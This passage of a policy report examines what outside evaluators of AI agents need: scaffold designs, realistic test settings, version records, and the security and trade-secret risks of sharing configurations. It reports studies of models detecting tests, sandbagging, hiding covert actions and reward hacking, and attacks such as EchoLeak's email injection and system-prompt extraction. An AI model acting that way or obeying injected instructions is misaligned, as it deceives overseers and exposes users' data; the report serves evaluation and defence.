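An evaluator who runs only the finished product gets a result for that model in that scaffold. If a coding agent fails to complete a simulated cyberattack, for example, the evaluator can see roughly where it stopped. But they may not be able to tell whether the model couldn't do the next step, lost a password it had found earlier when its context was compacted, or was stopped too soon by the scaffold.

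An evaluator who has the scaffold's design can check how the scaffold summarises the record and what makes it stop. OpenAI found the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol this way, after a score seemed to show that the model was poor at puzzle games.

An evaluator who has a version they can run and modify can also test the explanation. In the cyberattack example, they could put the password back into the record and restart from there. If the agent then succeeds, the product's failure offers little reassurance, because an attacker could fix the same problem with a better memory system. If it still fails, the evaluator has better evidence that the model lacks the ability. They could also switch off one part at a time, as Wang and colleagues did, or add retries and checks to see how much further the model gets.

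Testing a different model in the same scaffold is also useful, because companies often replace the model in a product while keeping much of the surrounding software. The CORE-Agent results show that a scaffold may not suit the new model as well as the old one. Running both models in the scaffold before the change would show whether any of the earlier results still apply.

The design can also reveal failures caused by the test. In Dan and colleagues' study, two scaffolds used a different copy of a programming tool than the grader did. This crashed the grader in 13 runs, which the researchers counted as failures. An outsider who saw only the scores would have had no reason to attribute these failures to anything but the model.

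A written description is enough for some of this work, such as predicting where the agent might lose information. The experiments require working code, or at least switches that the developer provides. Rebuilding a scaffold from a description is risky. Even METR had technical problems adapting Claude Code and Codex, and it started from existing versions. Codex is open source, so evaluators can modify it without OpenAI's help. For a private scaffold, they depend on the developer, which may regard the code as a commercial asset.

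## Matching the tested configuration to the claim and to the deployed system

When an evaluator can choose among several scaffolds, budgets and safeguard settings, the right combination to test depends on the claim the result has to support. Testing whether a model could ever carry out a cyberattack requires a different setup from testing whether ordinary customers could get it to do so.

### Three kinds of claim

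In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluators, OpenAI distinguishes claims about capability, comparison and safeguards.

A capability claim is a claim that a system can complete a certain type of task when set up to achieve its strongest credible performance. The evaluator should therefore test the system with the scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the report should describe the result as a lower bound.

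Tuning can also make a score too high, because a prompt refined on 50 test questions may work well only on those 50. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, publishes *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide recommends tuning on one set of questions, typically 70% to 80% of the total, and reporting results only from a separate set.

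A comparison claim is that one system outperforms another under the same conditions. To test one, the evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and either uses one scaffold for every model or chooses a small set of standard scaffolds in advance. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as an example. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it re-evaluated models under the new setup to keep the scores comparable.

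OpenAI suggests its own Codex as a possible shared scaffold for comparing coding agents. That could favour OpenAI's models, since GPT-5.4 did much better in Codex than in CORE-Agent. A comparison run only in Codex would therefore be weak evidence that a rival's model is worse.

A safeguard claim is that a system's protections are sufficient against a particular kind of attack. The evaluator should test the strongest attack that the relevant adversary could credibly mount. Misusers may build their own scaffolds, so the developer's scaffold is not always the relevant one to test. OpenAI warns that testing with simple prompting supports only a narrow claim about safeguards, while testing with too large a budget can exaggerate the problem.

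### One assistant under four configurations

An example with invented numbers shows why these results aren't interchangeable. Suppose an evaluator tests a coding assistant on 50 simulated break-ins.

| Purpose | Configuration | Break-ins completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Product as shipped, default settings, safeguards on, plain requests | 3 |
| Comparison | Shared scaffold, fixed budget, safeguards off | 18 |
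| Capability | Best available scaffold, large budget, safeguards off | 31 |
| Safeguards | Same as the capability test, but with safeguards on and testers attacking them | 12 |

The model completed 31 break-ins when tested with more resources and no safeguards, so the product's score of 3 doesn't measure the limit of the model's capability. The 31 is only a lower bound, because a better scaffold might raise it. The result also doesn't measure what ordinary users can do, because they have neither the scaffold used in that test nor a version without safeguards.

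The 12 successes against active safeguards are the best evidence of what a skilled outside attacker could do. If all 12 are among the 31, the safeguards blocked the other 19. A developer who cited the product's score of 3 as proof of strong safeguards would be relying on a test in which nobody tried to get around those safeguards.

If a rival model completes 20 break-ins in the shared scaffold, the fair comparison is with the 18 that the assistant's model completed in the same scaffold, and that difference could easily be chance. Comparing the rival's 20 with the assistant's 31 would credit the assistant's model with the effect of a better scaffold and a larger budget.

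The ordinary-use test doesn't fit any of OpenAI's three categories. The International Network does cover it, advising evaluators assessing a customer-facing application to approximate its real prompts, style of interaction and task complexity.

### When a model recognises a test

OpenAI does not resolve how outside evaluators should test for misaligned behaviour. It notes that a scaffold supporting longer work may also change the kinds of unintended behaviour evaluators need to monitor.

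These tests are especially vulnerable to evaluation awareness, which Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines as a model's ability to tell testing from deployment and adapt its behaviour accordingly. When Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the model scored at least 99.6% on each task, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, compared with 0% in the counterfactuals.

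An experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can affect its behaviour. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it took covert actions (roughly, misbehaviour that it concealed). The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it.

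A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model expressed it. Outside evaluators usually can't make such measurements because they lack access to the model's internals.

If invented tools or an odd system prompt reveal to a model that it is being tested, an evaluator with the real tools and prompt could build a more convincing test. But the task itself may still look suspicious. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between test awareness caused by the environment and test awareness caused by the task. A model might believe it is running in a real coding tool and still suspect a test because it has an easy opportunity to sabotage safety research.

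### Experiments with realistic configurations

Several 2026 studies use Petri, an open-source tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the results of tool calls. Souly and colleagues built a scaffold on Petri to imitate Claude Code, with a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools. They had to reverse-engineer Claude Code by inspecting the requests it sent to Anthropic's interface, which disclosure could have made unnecessary.

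The researchers first ran ordinary coding tasks in the imitation and asked models to tell the transcripts from AISI's real Claude Code sessions. Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right only 62% of the time. When they used sabotage scenarios instead, every model correctly picked out the evaluation more often. The imitation had removed most clues in the environment but not those in the task.

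In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. They measured the realism win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model considers a test transcript more realistic than a real one. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. These resources raised the average from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for reward hacking (getting credit through a shortcut), but didn't significantly change how often the models cheated.

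Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, ran models inside real coding products. Their tool, which Meridian Labs' *Dish* describes, keeps the product's own system prompt and tools while the auditor acts as its user. The realism win rates on coding scenarios were:

| Model | Standard Petri | Real coding scaffold |
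|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1% | 3% |

Only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant, and the real scaffolds didn't reduce how often models said they suspected a test.

A second technique did, in which a copy of the tested model criticised each of the auditor's proposed actions before it was taken and suggested how to make it more realistic. With this added to the real scaffold, Opus 4.7's score for expressed awareness fell from 0.31 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' stated suspicions apparently depended more on what the auditor wrote than on whether the surrounding scaffold was real.

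An unrealistic test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. When a broader set of tests used more realistic actions, scores for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios where it had evidence of wrongdoing and nobody to consult. The more realistic versions usually gave it someone to contact. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they appeared in routine work.

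Ahlqvist and colleagues also started tests with the first message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared the results with the original sessions. Even with the same tasks, neither technique alone raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%. AISI's imitation had done much better on ordinary tasks, but with older models and without matching each test to the session it came from. Both studies relied on models' judgements of realism, which may miss clues that affect behaviour.

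Other experiments also suggest that realistic prompts have a limited effect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), the system prompt explicitly stated that the models were in deployment, but the models still answered that they were being evaluated 15% to 55% of the time. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that better individual messages didn't make long tests more convincing, mainly because of the test's narrative structure and harmful scenario.

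Disclosing real prompts and tools therefore helps with the part of the problem caused by the environment. An evaluator testing for sabotage still has to invent a believable reason for the opportunity to arise.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried testing models without any invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off de-identified ChatGPT conversations after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

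These replays looked much more like ordinary use than traditional evaluations did. GPT-5.2 labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. On all three of the study's measures of awareness, the rates for replays were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use.

The study also shows how a mismatch between the test and the product can distort a forecast. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The replays predicted that this would happen in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but after release it happened in 35.2, about 21 times as many.

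To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with the same model, so any systematic difference from its real behaviour had to come from the testing environment and not from a change in what users asked. Differences between the testing environment and production accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, and they have since addressed the problem.

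Even apart from this, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model in only 11 of 20 categories of misbehaviour. They did better in the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, where they were more accurate in 8.

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tool calls depend on files and services that may have changed. The researchers used another model to simulate the tools in OpenAI employees' Codex sessions. They gave it the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. The realism win rate rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if a judge couldn't tell simulated sessions from real ones.

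Outside evaluators rarely have such data. As a substitute, Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outsider can therefore get a rough estimate for ordinary chat without the developer's logs. The study didn't test whether a public dataset would work as well for agents.

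### Changes after the test

A test that matches the product closely can still become outdated when the developer changes the configuration. In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse at its work. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights:

| Change | Period |
|---|---|
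| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 |
| System prompt instruction to write less | April 16 to April 20 |

An evaluator who tested Claude through the API would not have noticed the changes, because they didn't affect the API. A result from testing Claude Code at high effort in February would have been outdated by March 5. Users could still choose high effort, but most kept the new default.

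The deletion bug was harder to find. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews and automated tests, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments, one of them running only inside the company, made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact version that customers receive.

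The writing instruction limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and generally to 100 words in a final response. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a problem. In a broader set of tests later, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower on one evaluation.

A version record that listed the default effort setting would have shown the change to it immediately. It would also have shown the new line in the system prompt, but not the line's effect on coding. A record of the intended design would have been misleading about the bug, because in that design the software cleared old reasoning once. A record of the software version would at least have shown that something changed on March 26.

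A retest trigger is a rule that certain changes require a new test. It would have caught the bug only if the new test included a session left idle for more than an hour. Catching the effect of the writing instruction would have required many runs. Suppose a success rate falls from p₁ = 70% to p₂ = 67%. The number of independent runs each version needs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

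n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

This comes to about 3,750 runs per version. With 500 runs each, the evaluator would detect the drop only about one time in six. Using the same tasks for both versions reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

Anthropic says it will now run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will gradually release any change that could reduce intelligence. An outside evaluator with a smaller budget could run a short, fixed set of tasks after each update and save the full tests for changes to the model, tools, permissions, default effort, memory or safeguards. The developer would have to tell the evaluator about these changes.

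Misbehaviour can also vary over time within a single release. For the median category in the OpenAI study, Williams and colleagues found more variation within a release than between consecutive releases. They caution that system prompt updates and other adjustments during each release complicate the comparison. Users' requests may also have changed, so an evaluator without dated version records couldn't tell which of these changes caused a shift.

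### What a report should state

OpenAI and the International Network each recommend a list of details for evaluators to report or record. The lists overlap, but each leaves out something important for a deployed agent.

| Detail | OpenAI | International Network |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the test | Yes | Yes |
| Model | Yes | Version and host |
| Prompts | As part of the scaffold | Prompt templates |
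| Temperature and other sampling settings | Not named | Yes |
| Reasoning effort | Yes | Yes |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes | Left to other guidance |
| Budget | Turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost | Number of trials |
| Safeguards | Yes | On or off, and any jailbreaks tried |
| Version of the test code | Not named | Yes |
| Permissions and network access | Only tool access | Left to other guidance |
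| Changes that require a retest | Not named | Not named |

Some of these gaps follow from each document's purpose. The International Network focuses on automatically graded tests, mostly of capability, and excludes tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies. For agents, it refers evaluators to other guidance on scaffolds and sandboxes, including NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the US standards agency.

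NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced that draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers language models and agents, and gives voluntary advice on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It treats agents more broadly than the International Network's document does, but it is narrower than OpenAI's playbook because it deals only with automated benchmarks. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) urged NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation. It also pointed out that insurers and regulators increasingly rely on evaluation results, so an outdated score is not only a technical problem.

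OpenAI also wants reports to explain how evaluators checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers and evaluation awareness. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking. A reader with only the first figure would have overestimated the model, even with a perfect description of the configuration.

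For a deployed agent, the report should also list the agent's permissions and network access, the product's version number, the test dates and any known differences from what customers use. In the coding assistant example, the report might state alongside the capability result that the evaluator used its own scaffold to run a named model version at maximum effort, with safeguards off, no internet access and 100 million tokens per attempt. It would add that the shipped product runs at medium effort with safeguards on. A reader could then see why the score of 31 doesn't describe an ordinary customer's experience.

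OpenAI makes its recommendations subject to security and confidentiality concerns. Most of the example statement would reveal little about how the product works, so confidentiality is a poor reason to omit it. A full system prompt or scaffold design is more sensitive. The evaluator could describe it in a confidential annex and give its version number and date in the public report.

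## How a leaked configuration can help attackers

A confidential annex keeps a system prompt or scaffold design out of the public report, but the annex can leak. A thief could take an evaluator's laptop, or someone could leave the file in an open folder online. How much the leak would help an attacker depends on which part of the configuration it reveals and whether the attacker could have learned it by using the product.

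### What each part reveals

Refusal rules in a system prompt show what the developer has forbidden and which exceptions it allows. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule under which a model answers in more detail once a user has established an educational purpose. An attacker who had read that rule would know which pretext to try first. The rules also show what the developer left out. Of the 46 prompts that Zheng and colleagues say they recovered, 83% prohibited help with illegal activity in general, but only 46% mentioned malware or cyberattacks. A model may still refuse a request that its prompt doesn't mention, because of its training.

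An attacker can learn what an agent can do from its tool names and parameters. If these show that the payroll agent can read salary records and send emails, the attacker knows that it could email salary data outside the company. Zheng and colleagues recovered instructions from Claude Code showing that one subagent could only read files, while another ran commands under detailed rules about the code repository. An attacker would learn from these instructions which subagent was worth targeting.

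The list of data sources may be the most useful part for prompt injection. An attacker who learns that the payroll agent reads every new report in a public bug tracker can leave instructions for it there.

A description of the filters shows which text the developer checks and when. It might reveal that a filter reads users' messages but not the files the agent opens. A working copy of the filter would be much more dangerous, because an attacker could privately test different wordings against it until one passed. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model and use its safety classifiers could learn about weaknesses, and that this information would help adversaries if it leaked.

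If a developer has left a password or access token in a prompt, an attacker who obtains the prompt can use it immediately and keep using it until the owner cancels it. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen access tokens used by Drift, a chatbot made by Salesloft, and used them to take large volumes of customer data from Salesforce. Hurel and colleagues, who recount the case, don't say that the tokens came from a prompt, but it shows how much data an attacker can take with working credentials. Evaluators rarely need live credentials, because a test account and a list of the operations the real credential allows would usually serve them as well. A developer should therefore remove live credentials before sharing a configuration.

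If the underlying model is available through a public interface, an attacker can also use a leaked prompt and tool list to build a rough copy of the product and practise attacks on it without alerting the product's own monitors. The model's provider might still notice, and the copy would lack any filters that the developer runs separately.

### EchoLeak and trusted connections

A vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files, shows why an assistant's connections to data matter. Researchers at Aim Security Labs discovered it in early 2025 and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot could follow them when it processed the email and release private data.

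*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack whose steps each got past a different safeguard, without the user having to click on anything. The attacker's email evaded Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions. Microsoft also restricted which outside addresses the page could load content from, but the permitted list included a Microsoft domain through which the data could leave.

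EchoLeak depended on facts that a full configuration would contain: that the assistant reads email from strangers, that a filter screens it, and which addresses the system trusts. The researchers worked these out from outside, and a leaked document might have saved an attacker much of that work. However, EchoLeak did not arise from an evaluation, and Hurel and colleagues do not attribute it to a leaked configuration.

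Leaking the list wouldn't have created the weakness, however. If none of the addresses Microsoft permitted could have been used to send the data out, an attacker would have gained nothing from reading the whole list. A developer that shares such a list with an evaluator may also hear about a mistake in it before an attacker finds it.

### RUSI's risk ratings

Hurel and colleagues rate how much different kinds of evaluator access contribute to various security risks. They count tools and filters as "environment and scaffolding", not as "configuration". The table shows every risk for which they rated either category, along with their ratings for ordinary query access.

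| Risk | Configuration | Environment and scaffolding | Queries and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation of the model | Low | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Safeguard bypass | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Medium | Not applicable | Low |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Not applicable | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | High | Medium |

A high rating means the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and an attack would be significantly harder without it. A medium rating means the access meaningfully helps an attacker but isn't the main mechanism. Access persistence is the risk that someone keeps using access after the authorised period ends.

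For bypassing safeguards, the ability to send queries is rated higher than knowledge of the configuration. Anyone with an account on a public product can already send queries. On these ratings, a leaked prompt would give them some extra help with a bypass they could already attempt.

The matrix gives persistence a high rating because a backdoor in a connected tool could let an attacker back in. That applies to an evaluator with a live connection to the developer's systems, but a written description of a scaffold doesn't provide that connection. The matrix rates the risks of access, so it probably overstates some of the risks of sharing a document.

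The matrix also appears inconsistent in at least one place. Hurel and colleagues list login credentials among the data in the environment and scaffolding category, and elsewhere associate that category with credential compromise, yet the matrix marks credential compromise as not applicable to it. That entry doesn't mean it is safe to share a scaffold with its credentials.

The ratings come from published research, reported incidents and consultations with experts. The project drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative" and say they may change with context. They are a reasonable guide to what to worry about, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

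### Experiments that vary what the attacker knows

The most direct test would run the same attacks with and without knowledge of the configuration. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) comes closest. Li, Lin and colleagues gave 150 different system prompts to a chatbot based on GPT-4o and tried to recover each one with six extraction methods. They then attempted a prompt injection, first without a recovered prompt and then with the text each method produced. An injection counted as successful if the chatbot printed a specified phrase.

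| Source of the attacker's knowledge | Structural keywords recovered | Injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 13.3% |
| output2prompt | 0.3% | 40.7% |
| PRSA | 4.8% | 52.7% |
| T-GPS | 10.4% | 70.7% |
| Plain requests | 16.5% | 54.0% |
| RememberTheStart | 20.0% | 66.7% |
| ExtraHerO (Li and colleagues' method) | 30.9% | 76.7% |

Structural keywords are terms that matter to how the prompt works, such as the system's identity, its operations and its restrictions.

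Much of the rise from 13.3% to 76.7% may have come from new wording in the attack, or just from adding a passage of plausible text, rather than from knowing the prompt. Li and colleagues changed the wording when they added the recovered text, and success tripled even with output2prompt, which recovered almost none of the keywords.

The differences among the six methods are better evidence, because those attacks all used the same wording. Methods that recovered more keywords mostly led to more successful injections, and the best beat the worst by 36 points. T-GPS was an exception, since it recovered fewer keywords than plain requests but led to a success rate 17 points higher. The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest improvement, which is 6.67% in the text but about 27 percentage points as implied by the table.

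Li and colleagues ran similar tests on six agents that operate phones, websites or computers. Here the informed attack named a specific action, while the uninformed one referred only vaguely to a task. They report that the prompts their method recovered greatly helped the attacks overall, but that performance dropped on one agent, BrowserUse. A fairer comparison would have given the uninformed attacker an equally specific guess.

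In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) varied whether the attacker knew the user's exact task and the files or contacts involved. They used software to search for effective injections across 80 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals. Injections built to work across many tasks did at least as well as those tailored to one.

Hofer and colleagues offer a partial explanation that is also relevant to leaked tool lists. The agent already has its tool descriptions and the user's data in its context, so an injection can steer the model to use that information without the attacker supplying it. If this is right, exact tool names may be less useful to an attacker than they appear. The experiment can't confirm this, though, because every attacker in the study already knew the agent's prompt templates and tools.

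Access to the target model mattered more. Injections developed on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, but when the search software could query GPT-5 directly, about 5% of its injections succeeded. Rehearsal is therefore the more worrying use of a leaked configuration, because an attacker could practise on the same model and prompt that the deployment uses.

This evidence is weak. Neither study tested whether knowing a product's filters, permissions or scaffold makes an attack more likely to succeed, and the largest effect comes from a comparison that also changed the attack's wording. A better experiment would give skilled testers the same model and number of attempts, and randomly assign each tester to receive no information, the prompt, the tool list or the full configuration. Developers who already pay people to attack their products could run it cheaply.

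### What ordinary users can already extract

The main argument against worrying about leaked prompts is that attackers can often get them by asking. Early attackers simply asked the model to repeat its instructions. Newer methods use another model to plan the questions and adapt them after each reply.

Zheng and colleagues tried this on 41 commercial models in January 2026 and counted all of them as successfully extracted, 33 after a single request. Their 100% success rate measures whether different attempts produced similar answers, not whether the answers were accurate. Only 2% of the results were verbatim text, while 29% were detailed descriptions with specific rules and 68% contained only a basic identity and generic guidelines.

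Some of the models may not have had a hidden prompt to reveal. Zheng and colleagues reached them through OpenRouter's programming interface, and Anthropic, for example, doesn't apply its Claude apps' prompt to its own programming interface. A model with no such prompt could still describe its trained habits consistently. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong developer. Consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 in the researchers' controlled tests, but those models had real prompts to recover.

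The results for actual products are more convincing. When asked, Claude Code disclosed 6,973 tokens of its instructions. Across five other production assistants, the recovered prompts had an average similarity of 0.70 to reference versions, on a scale where 1 means an essentially identical meaning. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI, whose source code contains the true prompts, scored 0.87 and 0.67. These scores measure similarity in meaning, not the share of the text recovered, and a recovered prompt with the right general meaning may still get an important exception wrong.

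Telling a model to keep its prompt secret protects the prompt only partly. In controlled tests on four frontier models by Zheng and colleagues, such an instruction reduced the similarity between the extracted and original prompts by only 6%, and a much longer instruction describing known extraction techniques reduced it by 18.4%. When Li and colleagues tested their own extraction method, a secrecy instruction reduced the similarity from 81% to 73% and the share of keywords recovered from 50% to 15%. The instruction seems to have protected specific details better than the general meaning.

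Details are also harder to extract from some agents, where the attacker sees only actions, not the model's full response. Li and colleagues recovered 77% of the structural keywords from the agent MobileAgent, but only 4% from SeeAct, which has very long tool descriptions. The five older methods recovered no keywords in 24 of 30 tests.

Extraction is also limited to text the model has been given. That may not include the code that controls retries, the rules for compaction or the settings of a filter that runs outside the model. An attacker can guess at these by watching the product but can't get them by asking the model, so a scaffold design may be much harder to learn than a system prompt, unless the developer has published the code, as OpenAI has with Codex.

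Zheng and colleagues conclude that "prompt secrecy is not achievable with current technology", but their results support the weaker claim that developers can't rely on it. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists system prompt leakage among its 2025 top ten risks for language model applications (cited in Hurel and colleagues). Hofer and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography, and assume that attackers know how the whole system works. A developer who designs to that standard keeps credentials out of prompts and enforces permissions on the server, so an attacker who reads the prompt gains no access.

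### The risk that disclosure adds

If attackers can get some of this information anyway, the full chance of a leak overstates the risk of sharing it with an evaluator. The added risk is the chance that an attacker gets the information only because the evaluator had it:

added risk = P(leak through evaluator) × (1 − P(attacker gets it anyway))

The formula assumes that the two events are independent. With invented numbers, it gives:

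| Part shared | Leak through evaluator | Attacker gets it anyway | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 2% | 90% | 0.2% |
| Scaffold design | 2% | 20% | 1.6% |

The same evaluator with the same security adds eight times as much risk when it holds the scaffold design. Holding a prompt that the developer already publishes in full adds no risk.

An attacker "gets it anyway" only if the version they get is good enough for the attack. An attacker who has extracted the general meaning of a prompt, but not the exception that matters, would still gain from a leaked original. The 90% figure might therefore be right for a chatbot's refusal rules but far too high for the tool parameters of an agent like SeeAct.

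Nobody has good data for the 2% figure. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by third parties unlikely but give no number. Hurel and colleagues illustrate their risk categories with real incidents, none of which involves a deployment configuration leaking through an evaluator. The absence of such a case is only mildly reassuring, because they also note that companies disclose few incidents.

The closest example is more serious than a leaked prompt. In February 2023, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In another case, an Anthropic contractor left guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning in an openly accessible folder. Business Insider reported the exposure and found no evidence of malicious use. Neither case shows how often professional evaluators leak material,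 but both show that it can escape through an approved outsider without anyone breaking into the developer's systems.

The risk also grows with the number of evaluators. If five organisations each have an independent 2% chance of leaking the same scaffold design, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6%. The added risk rises from 1.6% to 7.7%. A developer could reduce the risk by giving the design only to evaluators whose tests depend on it.

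These percentages are the chance that an attacker learns something. To estimate the chance of harm, the developer has to multiply them by how much the information improves an attack. If the whole gap in Li and colleagues' chatbot experiment, about 63 percentage points, came from knowing the prompt, then sharing the prompt with one evaluator, at an added risk of 0.2%, would raise the expected success rate of such an attack by about 0.13 points. That is probably an overestimate, given the change in wording. The effect of knowing a scaffold design hasn't been measured. If it were 10 points, the result would be 0.16 points, similar to the figure for the prompt despite the much larger added risk.

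Even when the average is this small, a single leak could do serious damage by helping many attackers at once. The damage depends on how quickly the developer discovers the leak and can change what was exposed. The developer can cancel a credential in minutes and rewrite a refusal rule within a day. But if the leaked design exposes a weakness in how the scaffold handles untrusted files, rebuilding that part may take weeks, and attackers can exploit the weakness in the meantime.

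## Configurations as trade secrets

A leaked configuration can help competitors as well as attackers. A competitor could build the developer's methods into its own product, and the developer can't undo that by cancelling a credential or rewriting a refusal rule.

### What a competitor could copy

A system prompt contains rules and worked examples that its authors may have refined over many rounds of testing. The maker of a medical assistant, for instance, might have spent months finding wording that stops the model from relying on weak studies. A rival that obtained the prompt could skip most of that work, although it would still need access to the medical literature the assistant searches.

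Tool designs show how many tools the developer gives the model and how the developer describes them so that the model chooses the right one. Production prompts consist largely of tool instructions, so anyone who copies a full prompt also gets much of the tool design.

The scaffold may be the most valuable part of a configuration. Its code contains solutions to problems that may appear only after an agent has run for hours, such as what to keep when compacting a record or when to abandon a failing repair. A competitor can't get this code by questioning the model, but could run a stolen copy with its own model. The copy might not work well, because a scaffold that suits one model can limit another's performance, as the CORE-Bench results showed. An elaborate scaffold also isn't always better than a simple one.

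Hurel and colleagues are inconsistent about the risk of copying. One of their tables lists "capability reconstruction" as a risk of access to a configuration, but their risk matrix marks it as not applicable to configurations or scaffolding. Their definition of the term may explain the matrix, because it covers only knowledge of training methods, data and alignment techniques that would let someone replicate a model or build a similar one. A scaffold reveals little about how the developer trained the model. But a rival that already has a good model may want only the product around it, and the matrix has no separate category for the risk of copying that product. Their suggested controls do include contract clauses that protect intellectual property and restrict competition.

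### The legal test

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it through proper means. Improper means include theft, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering, which is studying a product to learn how it works.

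The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) similarly protects information only if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. The secret can be the "precise configuration and assembly" of components, so a scaffold built entirely from well-known techniques could qualify if outsiders don't know how the developer combined them.

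A developer can show its prompt to an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement without giving up trade secret protection. The agreement is evidence that the developer took reasonable measures to keep the prompt secret, and an evaluator who published it without consent could be liable under US and EU law. The EU's trade secrets directive makes an exception for people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. An evaluator who found a prompt instructing a model to deceive customers might be able to rely on this exception, but it would be harder to rely on for an ordinary weakness in a filter, which isn't necessarily misconduct.

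If the developer publishes the prompt, the published text is no longer secret. Anything the developer left out, such as the tool instructions missing from Anthropic's published prompts, could still be secret.

Prompts that users extract are the difficult case. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025), a law firm, asks whether details can still be a trade secret if the model freely outputs them. A court might decide that a prompt is readily ascertainable if any customer can get it with a few questions. The developer could reply that its terms of use forbid such questions, and that users usually recover the general meaning rather than the exact text. EU law allows people to learn secrets by testing a publicly available product, but prohibits acquiring them through conduct contrary to honest commercial practices. Extraction could arguably fall under either rule.

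### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

A lawsuit between two medical AI companies might have settled the question in the United States. OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' questions from the medical literature. In February 2025 it sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical, and Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie in federal court in Massachusetts.

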